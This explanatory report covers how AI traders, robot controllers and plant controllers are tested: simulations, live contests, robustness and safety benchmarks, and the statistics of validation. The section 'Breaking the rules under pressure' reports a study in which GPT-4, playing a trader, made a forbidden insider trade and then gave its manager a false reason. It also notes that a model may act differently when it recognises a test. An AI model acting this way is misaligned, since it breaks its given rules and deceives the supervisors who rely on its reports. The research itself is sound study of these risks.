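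A short prompt assigns each trader a style. A value investor looks for shares that are cheap relative to their dividends, a momentum trader follows price trends, and a market maker offers to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it. In one example, a speculator valued a share at $28 by dividing its expected dividend of $1.40 by the 5% interest rate. The market price was $29, so the speculator offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.

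The traders kept to their assigned styles even when losing money. Lopez-Lira concludes that language models try to follow instructions and do not seek profit by default. Prices in the simulation often moved towards the shares' underlying value, but some mixtures of traders produced bubbles or reacted too slowly to news. A bubble in such a market may therefore reflect the researcher's choice of prompts more than any tendency of the model.

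The model's obedience is a risk for a firm that uses it. A model told to follow trends will probably keep doing so in a crash, when a human trader might stop and ask whether to continue. Lopez-Lira also warns that traders built on similar models could all react to certain market conditions in the same way.

### Why the findings on herding differ

| Experiment | Traders | What they act on | Behaviour |
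|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Q-learning programs | Payoffs from their own past decisions | Run together on sound funds when there is default risk |
| Anand and colleagues | Copies of DeepSeek R1 | Written rules, with no practice | Split when the outcome depends on the others |
| Dou and colleagues | Two or more Q-learning programs | Past prices, asset values and profits | Trade less than under competition |
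| Hansen and Lee | Four language models | A private signal, past trades and the price | Follow their own signals unless told that herding pays |
| Lopez-Lira | Language models with assigned styles | Order book, past prices and dividends | Varies with the mixture of styles |

Most of the disagreement comes from the design. Hansen and Lee count only imitation as herding, and the Q-learning programs that joined the run on the fund did not imitate anyone. Each avoided staying because of its own bad experience, and they acted alike because they had all had the same experience. This was clearly herding by the usual, broader definition, which does not require imitation.

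Even identical traders could behave differently in these two markets, because the rewards also differ. In the fund game, every redemption makes staying less attractive, which gives investors a reason to join a run. In the basic version of the Federal Reserve experiment, each sale lowers the price, which makes further selling less attractive.

Results depend on how a model reaches its decisions as well as on the design of the experiment. Anand and colleagues put both kinds of investor into the same game and still got opposite results under default risk. A market supervisor who knew only that two funds "use AI" could not tell which behaviour to expect. Less herding is also not always better, since traders who quickly follow a well-informed seller, for example, can help the price reach the right level sooner. Liu, in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a discussion of Hansen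 and Lee's paper, notes that AI could either increase or reduce herding, and that the effect on stability is also uncertain.

*Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration between the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, directly examines correlated behaviour. It places language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compares their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out what makes the models' decisions more alike, whether stress amplifies this similarity, and which interventions change it. In June 2026, BIS described the project as ongoing, with a working prototype and a report planned.

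Choosing a portfolio is closer to a fund manager's job than deciding whether to redeem one share. The comparison with fixed rules is also useful because conventional programs can herd too. Without it, researchers could blame AI for behaviour that any automated manager would show.

### How much a toy market can show

One objection to all these experiments is that their markets are too simple. Real investors can choose among thousands of assets, borrow money, hire people and change their minds. A fund with one investment and a choice between two actions leaves out most of the ways a run might start or stop.

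Hansen and Lee acknowledge that they have not modelled a realistic market, but argue that a controlled setting lets them observe what they couldn't see in real trading data. If a hundred funds sell on the same day, an outsider can't tell whether they copied one another or all received the same bad news. In the experiment, the researchers can tell because they know every trader's private signal.

Dou and colleagues call their simulations a proof of concept. They deliberately gave the programs little information, and when they added longer records of past prices and orders, collusion through punishment became stronger. Collusion also persisted when they replaced the market's price-setting rule with another learning program. These results are good evidence that the collusion does not depend on those simplifications. In a real market, new competitors can also enter when profits are high. The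 programs colluded less in larger groups, which suggests that such entry would reduce collusion.

Anand and colleagues argue that their game captures the logic of other crises, including bank runs and attacks on currencies, in which one person's exit makes it riskier for others to remain. This supports the idea that similar failures could occur elsewhere, but not an estimate of how often. They also have not yet mixed the two kinds of AI investor in one market, and a real fund would have human investors as well.

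Simple markets are enough to disprove the general claim that a trading program is safe for the market if it performs well alone. When Anand and colleagues ran their game with a single AI investor and no default risk, both the Q-learning program and the language model switched from redeeming to staying at about the right point. But with 30 investors, some of the language models redeemed from funds that were worth staying in. To estimate how likely this is in a real market, researchers would need data on which models investors use and how those models have responded to past shocks.

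### Contests with real money

Live contests avoid the problem of artificial prices. They are also forward tests, in which the models trade on prices from after their training. A test on old prices can mislead because a language model may have read about what happened next.

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, which the research company Nof1 launched in October 2025. Six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures, and no person chose their trades. They traded with borrowed money, which multiplied gains and losses. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 was up 5%. Losses were 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 45% for Grok 4, 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63% for GPT-5. Together, the six had lost more than a quarter of their money.

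The ranking is weak evidence of skill. The average return was −28%, with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. Qwen finished about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, but the best of six equally skilled traders would typically finish about 1.3 above it by luck alone. The models also traded the same few currencies over the same days, so one movement in the crypto market could determine several models' ranks at once.

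In a second season, later in 2025, the models traded US shares, each under several sets of instructions. An experimental version of Grok came first, with an average gain of about 12%. Varying the instructions was an improvement because it helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt. But all the versions traded in the same two weeks, and a strategy that worked then may fail at other times.

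The losses show the risk of letting a model trade alone better than the ranking does. A model with no limit on borrowing or total loss can lose over half its money in less than three weeks, whether through bad judgement or bad luck. The $10,000 stakes were too small to move prices much, so the contests provide no evidence about the herding and collusion that appeared in the simulations.

### Breaking the rules under pressure

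A model can also make a profitable trade that is illegal. In 2023 Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested this by having GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play a trader at an imaginary firm. The firm was doing badly, and the manager demanded better results. A colleague then gave the model a secret tip about a merger. The model had been told that the firm did not allow trading on such information, but in about three-quarters of runs it bought the shares anyway. When the manager asked about the trade, it usually gave a false reason and left out the tip.

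GPT-4 is several generations old, so that result is now a dated measure of how models behave. It still showed that a model could break a rule it had been given and then mislead its supervisor, without being told to do either. It also exposed a weakness in supervision that relies on the model's explanations, because the manager received a plausible account of an illegal trade.

In a later experiment, *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), economists at the Bank of Italy asked several language models to act as head of a financial firm and decide whether to use customers' money to cover the firm's debts. The models differed widely in how likely they were to do so. Their answers also depended on the expected profit and the regulations in the scenario, much as economists would predict for people. A bank therefore cannot judge one model by a test of another, or assume that a model that behaves well in a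 profitable year will also behave well when the bank is in trouble.

Both experiments used invented firms, and a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. They also omitted many of a real bank's controls. For instance, compliance departments keep restricted lists that block trades in companies about which the bank holds confidential information. Such a list could have stopped GPT-4's purchase if someone had put the merging company on it, but it would not have addressed the model's false explanation to its manager.

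## Laboratory and field tests of learned robot and plant controllers

Researchers can test a robot controller in simulation, much as they test AI traders, and then repeat the test on a physical machine. Most of the recent tests concern vision-language-action models such as π0. Simulated tests can run to hundreds of thousands of trials, while physical tests usually have far fewer. For process plants, the best-documented case is a reinforcement learning controller that has run part of a Japanese chemical plant since 2022.

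### How a vision-language-action model learns

Developers often start with a vision-language model, which is already trained to connect pictures with words. They then collect demonstrations, typically by having a person steer a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and each movement. The usual training method, behaviour cloning, adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to produce the movement that the person made in the same situation. In use, the model outputs movements in batches.

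In a conventional robot program, an engineer can find the rule that keeps the gripper closed until the arm is above the bin, but a learned model contains no such rule. Its code only describes how to combine the inputs with the parameters, whose values determine whether the same code packs boxes or folds towels. Behaviour also depends on the software around the model. *Physical AI* (2026) treats the parameters, the software that decodes actions and the runtime settings as a single deployed version, and recommends repeating a fixed set of tests whenever the model is compressed or moved to new hardware.

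Developers therefore have to find out by experiment what a model has learned. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave several models a blank instruction, and on one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as with the original instruction. The researchers then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task anyway. They also did much worse when the target object moved than when other objects appeared beside it, which suggests that they had partly memorised positions. A factory robot with this weakness could pass every test with its usual part and still pick up that part when asked for a different one.

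### Robustness tests in simulation

Fei and colleagues built their tests on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks for one robot arm. They kept the tasks and changed one condition at a time. The model π0 succeeded in 94% of runs under the original conditions, 16% when the camera viewpoint changed, and 7% when the arm started in a different position.

Newer models do better on average, but the improvement is uneven. In tests from June 2026 reported in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0's successor, π0.5, scored 84.6% across all the changes, compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. A controller described in *ΔWAM* (2026) performs almost as well when the arm starts in a different position, but still fails in about four out of ten runs after the camera or object layout changes.

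| Controller | Source | Original | Camera | Arm's start | Lighting | Layout | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
| UniVLA | Fei and colleagues | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 34.3% | 71.8% |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 58.4% | 91.2% |

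Changes in lighting reduce performance less, partly because many robots carry a second camera on the wrist, close to the object. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (September 2026) found similar weaknesses in six models. Their scores averaged 95% under changed lighting, but 58% after camera changes and 60% after changes to the robot. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest under the original conditions but only 40% after the camera changes. A buyer who relied on the original ranking could have chosen one of the worst models for a site where people often knock the camera.

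The seven models in *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a November benchmark, kept only 50% to 65% of their original success rates. AVA-VLA dropped from 95% to 50%, and CogACT from 94% to 58%. The September and November benchmarks differ in what they change and by how much, so these scores don't show that models got worse between those months.

#### Faults that the camera cannot detect

A robot's hardware also changes with use. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eleven such changes, including twisted cameras, worn gripper pads and poor calibration, in more than 880,000 runs with nine models. For the eight models that completed all the tasks, average success was 93% with the original setup, 91% at the mildest of five levels of change, 77% at the middle level and 51% at the most severe. The camera twist was 2 degrees at the mildest level and 25 degrees at the most severe.

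Some faults leave the camera image unchanged. If the calibration between the camera and the arm is wrong, for example, every movement goes off at a slight angle. A version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on altered scenes succeeded in 79% of runs with a moved camera, compared with 59% for the ordinary version. With poor calibration, the two versions scored 66% and 67%, so the extra training had not helped. Another model, Cosmos Policy, dropped from 97% to 42% when its control loop ran at the wrong rate. A firm that tested its robots only with new lighting and camera angles could miss both problems.

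A robot controller can tolerate one disturbance and still perform poorly under another. X-VLA's success rate stayed at 97% with poor calibration but was only 30% with a moved camera. Many other models output a change from the hand's current position, whereas X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach. Cui and colleagues suggest that this lets X-VLA keep correcting a calibration error instead of accumulating it.

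### Trials on physical robots

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four models on a real robot arm that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. The data come from about 990 runs, including 396 in which people steered the same arm by remote control. The best model took about seven times as long per item as the people did. Arkhangelskiy adapted each model using its developer's default method, so a specialist team might have got better results.

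*The VLA Reality Check*, a talk about the same project, reported that as of April 2026 the best model had 5% of human throughput and a person had to help about once every four minutes. That is twenty times slower than a human, whereas the paper's figure was seven times, so the talk and the paper probably measured throughput differently. Blocking the external camera lowered performance by 22 percentage points for GR00T and by 6 for OpenPI, a version of π0.5.

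Developers' own results depend heavily on the task, according to Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI:

| Trial | Reported reliability | Speed and help |
|---|---|---|
| Figure's humanoid sorting parcels in a one-hour unedited video | 95% | About four times slower than a worker; recovered from its own difficulties |
| Physical Intelligence's robot on difficult tasks, such as using a key | About 52% on average | About five times slower than a person when using a key |
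| Commercial warehouse picking and unloading | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Near human speed or faster; Amazon's Vulcan asks for help with items it cannot handle |

The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists, not from published logs. Rivière and Denain attribute the high reliability to simple tasks in stable surroundings that the operator can arrange to suit the robot. Even at 99.9% reliability, a robot that makes 500 picks an hour fails about once every two hours, which leaves regular work for people.

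*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a larger trial, in which 96 robots completed 9,834 physical runs. There were 30 fault incidents, which affected 22 of the robots. About 65 robots were moving at a time, except during a lunch break. Some robots succeeded in most of their runs, while others failed in most. Differences in tasks or setup may explain part of this variation, but the fleet's average success rate would still be a poor guide to how any one robot performs.

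Such detailed records are unusual. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 papers that followed standard practice and found that most used 10 to 20 runs per condition and none gave a margin of error. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that many papers also omit how often people intervened, so readers cannot tell how much of a high success rate depended on human help. *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a study of industrial robots, uses a more informative method, counting every case in which a person had to step in because the robot had collided with something, got stuck repeating a motion, or disturbed the scene too badly to continue.

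### Whether learned controllers avoid harm

Most robot tests count a run as successful if the object ends up in the right place, even if the robot damages something on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety limits to existing simulated tasks. A run counted as unsafe if, for instance, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons (about the weight of 20 kilograms), the robot pushed a nearby object more than 5 millimetres, or it tilted a carried object more than 15 degrees.

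Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but between 18% and 28% of their runs broke at least one limit. In a separate set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one. The scenes contained no people, so these aren't injury rates, and some violations, such as pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres, may do no harm. Fan and colleagues also scored the severity of the worst violation, because forces of 201 and 500 newtons count equally in a simple tally.

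In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked for spills, collisions and steps done in the wrong order. Between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke a safety rule. A model's success rate did not predict how often it broke a rule. Fine-tuned versions of π0 and π0.5 both completed about 32% of the tasks, but π0 broke a rule in 24% of runs and π0.5 in 17.5%.

A robot can also appear safe because it does nothing. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 touched a relevant object in only 41% of runs and broke a rule in 54% of those, or about 22% of all runs. After fine-tuning, it touched a relevant object in 84% of runs and broke a rule in 21% of those, or about 17.5% of all runs. Its overall violation rate fell only a little, although the rate among runs where it touched an object fell by more than half. π0 also broke rules in a smaller share of the runs where it touched an object, but its overall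 violation rate rose because it touched objects far more often.

#### People, fragile objects and dangerous instructions

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from LIBERO-RIG, tested whether robots could work around simulated human hands. Any violation of a safety rule ended the run and counted as a failure. π0.5, the best model overall, succeeded in 55% of runs when the hands were still and 59% when they moved. With unfamiliar objects and hand positions, it succeeded in 51% of runs and collided in 10%. A conventional motion planner succeeded in 87% of runs without any collisions, but it had exact information about the scene, which a camera does not supply.

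Training on ten times as many demonstrations reduced π0.5's collisions in the unfamiliar scenes only from 12.7% to 10%. All the demonstrations were free of collisions, so the model had no examples of near misses or how to recover from them. Handling fragile objects may also require different training data. In the ManiGuard tests, more demonstrations of safe behaviour barely improved performance on a cabinet task in which models often knocked objects over.

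*LIBERO-Safety* tested refusal with two other models that judged from a still image whether an instruction was safe. One refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a less obvious physical hazard, and 20% of the most subtle ones. The other refused 56%, 72% and 36%. Each figure covers only five tasks, each tried ten times. Neither model controlled a robot. A vision-language-action model normally outputs only movements, so a refusal would have to come from a planner or filter placed before it. Deliberately misleading instructions can also make a robot behave dangerously, and *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) includes them in its tests alongside hazards such as hot surfaces and excessive force.

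*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether three vision-language models could classify a robot's current safety state and warn of an imminent collision. The best score on either task was 56%, on a measure that weights rare and common outcomes equally. A monitor this weak could not serve as an independent limit on a robot controlled by another language model.

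There is less evidence on whether controllers stop when they are uncertain, and the usual scoring discourages stopping. In LIBERO-Safety, a robot that halts near an obstacle and runs out of time fails the task, although halting may have been right. PhAIL treats an attempt that triggers a safety stop as a hard failure, like losing an item. That is reasonable for measuring output, but training a model on such scores would reward it for continuing when uncertain. A better test would include tasks that the robot cannot do safely and count a prompt stop as correct.

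### What an average success rate hides

A robot that drops three boxes in every hundred runs has the same 97% success rate as one that drops two and, in another run, swings its arm across a walkway. A safety engineer needs to know what happened in the failed runs and whether any of the successful ones came close to hurting someone.

An average success rate can also hide a condition in which most runs fail. π0 succeeded in 94.2% of the original LIBERO runs but only 15.8% of those with a changed camera view. If the camera were out of place for 1% of working time, the robot's overall success rate would fall only to 93.4%. But the extra failures would come in quick succession, perhaps during one shift. Several robots could also fail together if the same maintenance crew had moved all their cameras.

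A test may miss rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has about a 5% chance of appearing in 500 runs, the number LIBERO-RIG used for each condition, and a 0.3% chance of appearing in 30. Testing one change at a time may also miss a fault that occurs only when two changes combine, such as a worn gripper and a wet package.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Simulation lets researchers try dangerous situations cheaply and repeat them exactly. But a simulator only approximates friction, contact, liquids and the appearance of a scene. LIBERO-Safety acknowledges that its simulator also cannot fully represent hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour.

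Peng and colleagues ran three models in twelve matched situations, with 30 simulated and 30 physical runs in each. Success rates in simulation and on the real arm were strongly correlated (0.91), but rates of safety violations were almost uncorrelated (0.09). One model opened a drawer only after knocking over an object, both in simulation and on the real arm, so simulation had revealed a real hazard, though it could not predict how often the hazard would occur.

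Part of the mismatch may come from the experiment itself, because the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a person judged the physical runs while software judged the simulated ones. The experiment also covered only twelve situations. Even so, a developer cannot simply present a simulator's violation rate as an upper limit on the robot's errors in a factory.

NVIDIA, which develops robot simulators, warns that a model tested in the same simulator that produced its training data may score well only because it has memorised the setup. Developers can make simulated scenes more realistic by reconstructing them from photographs, but NVIDIA says this can take more than an hour per scene.

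Errors in a robot arm's movement can reduce success more than errors in its reported position. In the LIBERO-RIG study, OpenVLA-OFT performed as well as before when researchers corrupted the arm position it received, probably because it could locate the arm in the camera images. When they added a 2-centimetre error to the position used by the arm's own controller, the success rate fell from 96% to 47%. A simulator that assumes perfect motion control would miss that failure, even if its images were realistic.

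### A distillation column under AI control

Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of plant control systems, and the chemical company JSR field-tested a reinforcement learning controller at a JSR plant in early 2022. The controller ran a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point. The column purified butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support.

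Conventional controllers had not managed this task well. Rain or snow could suddenly change the temperature, and using more waste heat could conflict with keeping the level and product quality stable. The AI learned to balance these aims in a simulated plant. Yokogawa (2022) says the companies then compared its choices with live plant data and with past operating data, including data from earlier problems. Experienced operators also judged its proposed settings.

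For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The AI began making decisions when the companies let it set the valves itself, within fixed limits. The plant's existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment remained active, and operators could switch the AI off and return to conventional control.

The AI then ran the column for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. If it adjusted the valves as often as the operators had, it made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments. The test covered only one column during one winter, so it could not show how the AI would handle the summer or a rare equipment fault.

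The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year. By then the plant belonged to ENEOS Materials, which had taken over JSR's rubber business. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI handled outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and that it used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had. The companies kept the same model after modifying the plant, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. An ENEOS manager has since said that the AI has run for more than four years without model-related problems.

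This evidence is stronger than a robot's score on a simulated task because most of it comes from real operating conditions. But it all comes from the supplier and its customer, and neither has published an error rate or how often a limit overrode the AI. The model continued to work after the plant was modified, but the earlier test results did not guarantee that it would.

Yokogawa has since installed several cooperating AI controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, on a unit that uses a chemical called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electricity, with a detailed evaluation still under way in October 2025. Engineers tested the controllers on simulated disturbances, introduced them one section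 at a time and kept the plant's interlocks in place, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. Unlike in the single-column test, one controller's adjustment can disturb a section that another controller is stabilizing.

Other chemical companies still have operators review AI recommendations before changing plant settings. Evonik does this at plants in Germany and Belgium, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. One unit used 6% less steam on average after operators received the AI's dashboard. Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the AI's results to its control systems, and the recommendations would become AI decisions if operators no longer reviewed them.

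### When a separate system protects people

Developers respond to the poor safety scores by arguing that a learned controller need not be safe on its own. The ENEOS manager said the company's AI was "never the only safety barrier", and Amazon's Vulcan robots work in an area that people stay out of. A model that collides in 10% of simulated runs may still pose little danger to people if it operates behind a working fence or interlock. The benchmarks test the model without these protections, so their results do not predict injuries.

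Protective systems do not prevent every loss that a poor controller can cause. A fence does not stop a robot from crushing a product or bending its own gripper. A high-level alarm on a distillation column can prevent an overflow, but it does not measure purity, so the column could make unsaleable butadiene while every safety reading is normal. A protective system may also cause losses when it works correctly, because the plant may have to stop and restart each time a poor controller drives the process to a limit.

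People also have to enter the protected area when a robot needs help. If PhAIL's best model needed help every four minutes throughout an eight-hour shift, a person would approach the robot about 120 times. These visits resemble maintenance work, during which most recorded US robot deaths happened. Frequent interruptions give people more reason to skip locking off the robot's power.

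## How much testing would validate an AI decision-maker

A few hundred runs can show that a robot usually succeeds, but not that it almost never hits someone with its arm. The rarer a failure has to be, the more testing it takes to show that it is rare enough. Trading firms also have only one history of market prices to test on, and they can search it until some strategy looks good.

### The rule of three

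Suppose a machine has dangerous failures at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without one is e^(−λn). A tester who has seen no failures can rule out any rate that would have made such a clean record unlikely. With the usual threshold of 5%, the highest rate that remains plausible is the one for which:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n hours without a failure. The rule also works for separate trials, so 300 picks without a failure support a claim of at most one failure in 100.

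To support a claim of no more than one dangerous failure per million hours, a machine must run for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take one machine running day and night about 342 years, or a thousand machines 125 days. The target is reasonable because it lies within the range covered by performance levels, the grades for a machine's protective functions. A thousand robots that only just met it would together still have about nine dangerous failures a year.

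By this measure, even the best plant evidence is modest. The AI that controlled a Japanese distillation column ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover, which supports a claim of no more than one takeover in 280 hours. Four years of continuous running without a problem would support a claim of no more than one in about 11,700 hours.

The test is also hard to pass. A machine whose true rate is exactly one failure per million hours has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without one. To have a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the claimed rate. If one failure occurs, the required test time rises to about 4.7 million hours.

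The original argument concerned aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, one copy of the software would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, makes similar calculations for self-driving cars and concludes that they would need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

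A factory robot is easier to validate. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure in 10 million hours, so a target of one failure per million hours falls in their "moderate" band. Testing can show that a robot meets that target, but only if the supplier has a large fleet, such as a thousand robots, and people have to work near those robots before the evidence exists.

Simple protective devices avoid this problem because engineers can calculate their failure rates from the known failure rates of a few parts. The Siemens emergency-stop design has a calculated rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which would take a thousand units about 68 years to confirm by testing. This kind of calculation suits parts that wear out or break, but software does neither, as Butler and Finelli point out. Its faults are there from the start and appear when an input triggers them.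 The same is true of a learned model, and nobody can list its faults by reading its parameters.

Faster testing can help if the system makes decisions slowly. A plant controller that adjusts its valves every 15 minutes makes 4 million decisions in a million hours. To show that it fails less than once in that time, the rule of three requires 12 million decisions without a failure. A simulator could run them in two weeks at a tenth of a second each. But the result would be an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate in the plant.

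### What an update does to the evidence

The rule of three applies only if the software stays the same. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the same version of the software. A supplier that runs a thousand robots continuously and releases a new model every 30 days collects 720,000 hours on each version. Even if no robot fails, that record supports a claim no stronger than one failure in 240,000 hours.

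Repairs raise the same problem because a fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. Repairs also improve reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. After 40 failures in one military-style command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

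Littlewood and Strigini also use Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. If the tester starts with no opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of another thousand. In their example, a tester who wants to conclude from only a thousand hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours essentially has to believe that before starting.

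With conventional software, some of that prior belief can come from inspecting a simple design. Engineers can inspect less in a learned controller, so more of the evidence has to come from testing.

Evidence gathered before a change still has some value afterwards. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Before the tests, the assessor is 80% sure that the failure probability is below one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

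Under these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 clean summer ones. If the car has also completed 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises the assessor's minimum justified confidence from 84% to 90%. Further winter driving adds little, because it cannot show whether summer is no worse than winter.

The car's software does not change in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates for later work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) had already proposed a related method for new software versions. Both methods depend on the assessor's confidence that the new situation is no worse than the old one, which is hard to justify for a retrained model. In Peng and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning made π0 better at its tasks but raised its overall rate of safety violations.

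The tests must also represent the conditions of use. A thousand robots that handle cardboard boxes for 125 days provide little evidence about how they would handle plastic bags. A fleet's hours provide less evidence if all its robots work in similar buildings, because a condition missing from one building is probably missing from the others.

Poor records can weaken the evidence further. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. It can stop the car needlessly or miss a danger. In their hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, it makes each mistake twice. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor couldn't tell this from a case with four missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries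 to use such a log cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

Even detailed logs don't record what would have happened if a monitor had not stopped a car or a robot arm, so an analyst has to reconstruct it, usually with a simulation.

### The best of 100 useless strategies

A trading firm can test a strategy on years of past prices in an afternoon. Firms usually score this test, called a backtest, with the Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. The ratio is the strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns and converted to an annual figure. A ratio of 1 over many years is good.

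A strategy with no skill has a true ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over one year varies by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1. A single such strategy would therefore reach 2.5 less than 1% of the time. But a developer who tries 100 such strategies and keeps the one with the highest measured ratio has selected the luckiest.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximate formula for the expected ratio of the best of N independent strategies without skill, measured over one year:

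(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Here γ is a constant of about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 100 strategies, this gives:

0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680 ≈ 2.53

More data reduces the effect of luck. Over y years, the expected best ratio falls in proportion to the square root of y.

| Useless strategies tried | Best ratio expected on 1 year of data | Best ratio expected on 5 years | Years of data needed to bring it down to 1 |
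|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

Bailey and colleagues conclude that a developer with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent versions of a strategy. Beyond that, the developer is almost certain to find one with a Sharpe ratio of 1 on that data but no skill. Holding back some data for a final test doesn't solve the problem, because the developer can test another version on the same held-back data whenever one fails. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the next six months of prices.

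*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects for the search by raising the threshold a strategy must pass. Its test compares the strategy's ratio with the ratio that luck alone would probably give the best of all the strategies tried, rather than with zero. According to *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a technical blog post, this threshold is the formula above multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratios across the trials. The test also allows for returns that do not follow a normal curve, such as those of a strategy that makes small steady gains and occasionally suffers a huge loss.

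In the example of 100 strategies and one year of data, the hurdle is 2.53. A strategy with a measured ratio of 2.5 would score about 99% if it were the only one tried. After the correction, it scores about 49%, far below the usual pass mark of 95%.

To apply the correction, a firm has to know how many strategies it tried, and language models make that harder. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) warns that an agent that proposes and refines strategies in a loop can run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any results. Each score also shapes the agent's next proposal. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes how this gradually fits the strategy to the data meant to test it. The firm would need to log every attempt, including those the agent discarded, and estimate how many were really different from one another.

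Even a genuine Sharpe ratio provides little evidence about rare malfunctions. To show that a trading program sends runaway orders on no more than one in 2,500 trading days, or one day in ten years, a firm would need 7,500 trading days without any, which is 30 years. Knight's Power Peg function had been out of use for nine years when an order activated it.

### When the model has already read the answers

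A language model's training data may also cover the test period. If the model is given headlines from early 2024 and asked which shares to buy, it can pick companies that its training data shows did well, instead of forecasting. Researchers call this look-ahead bias.

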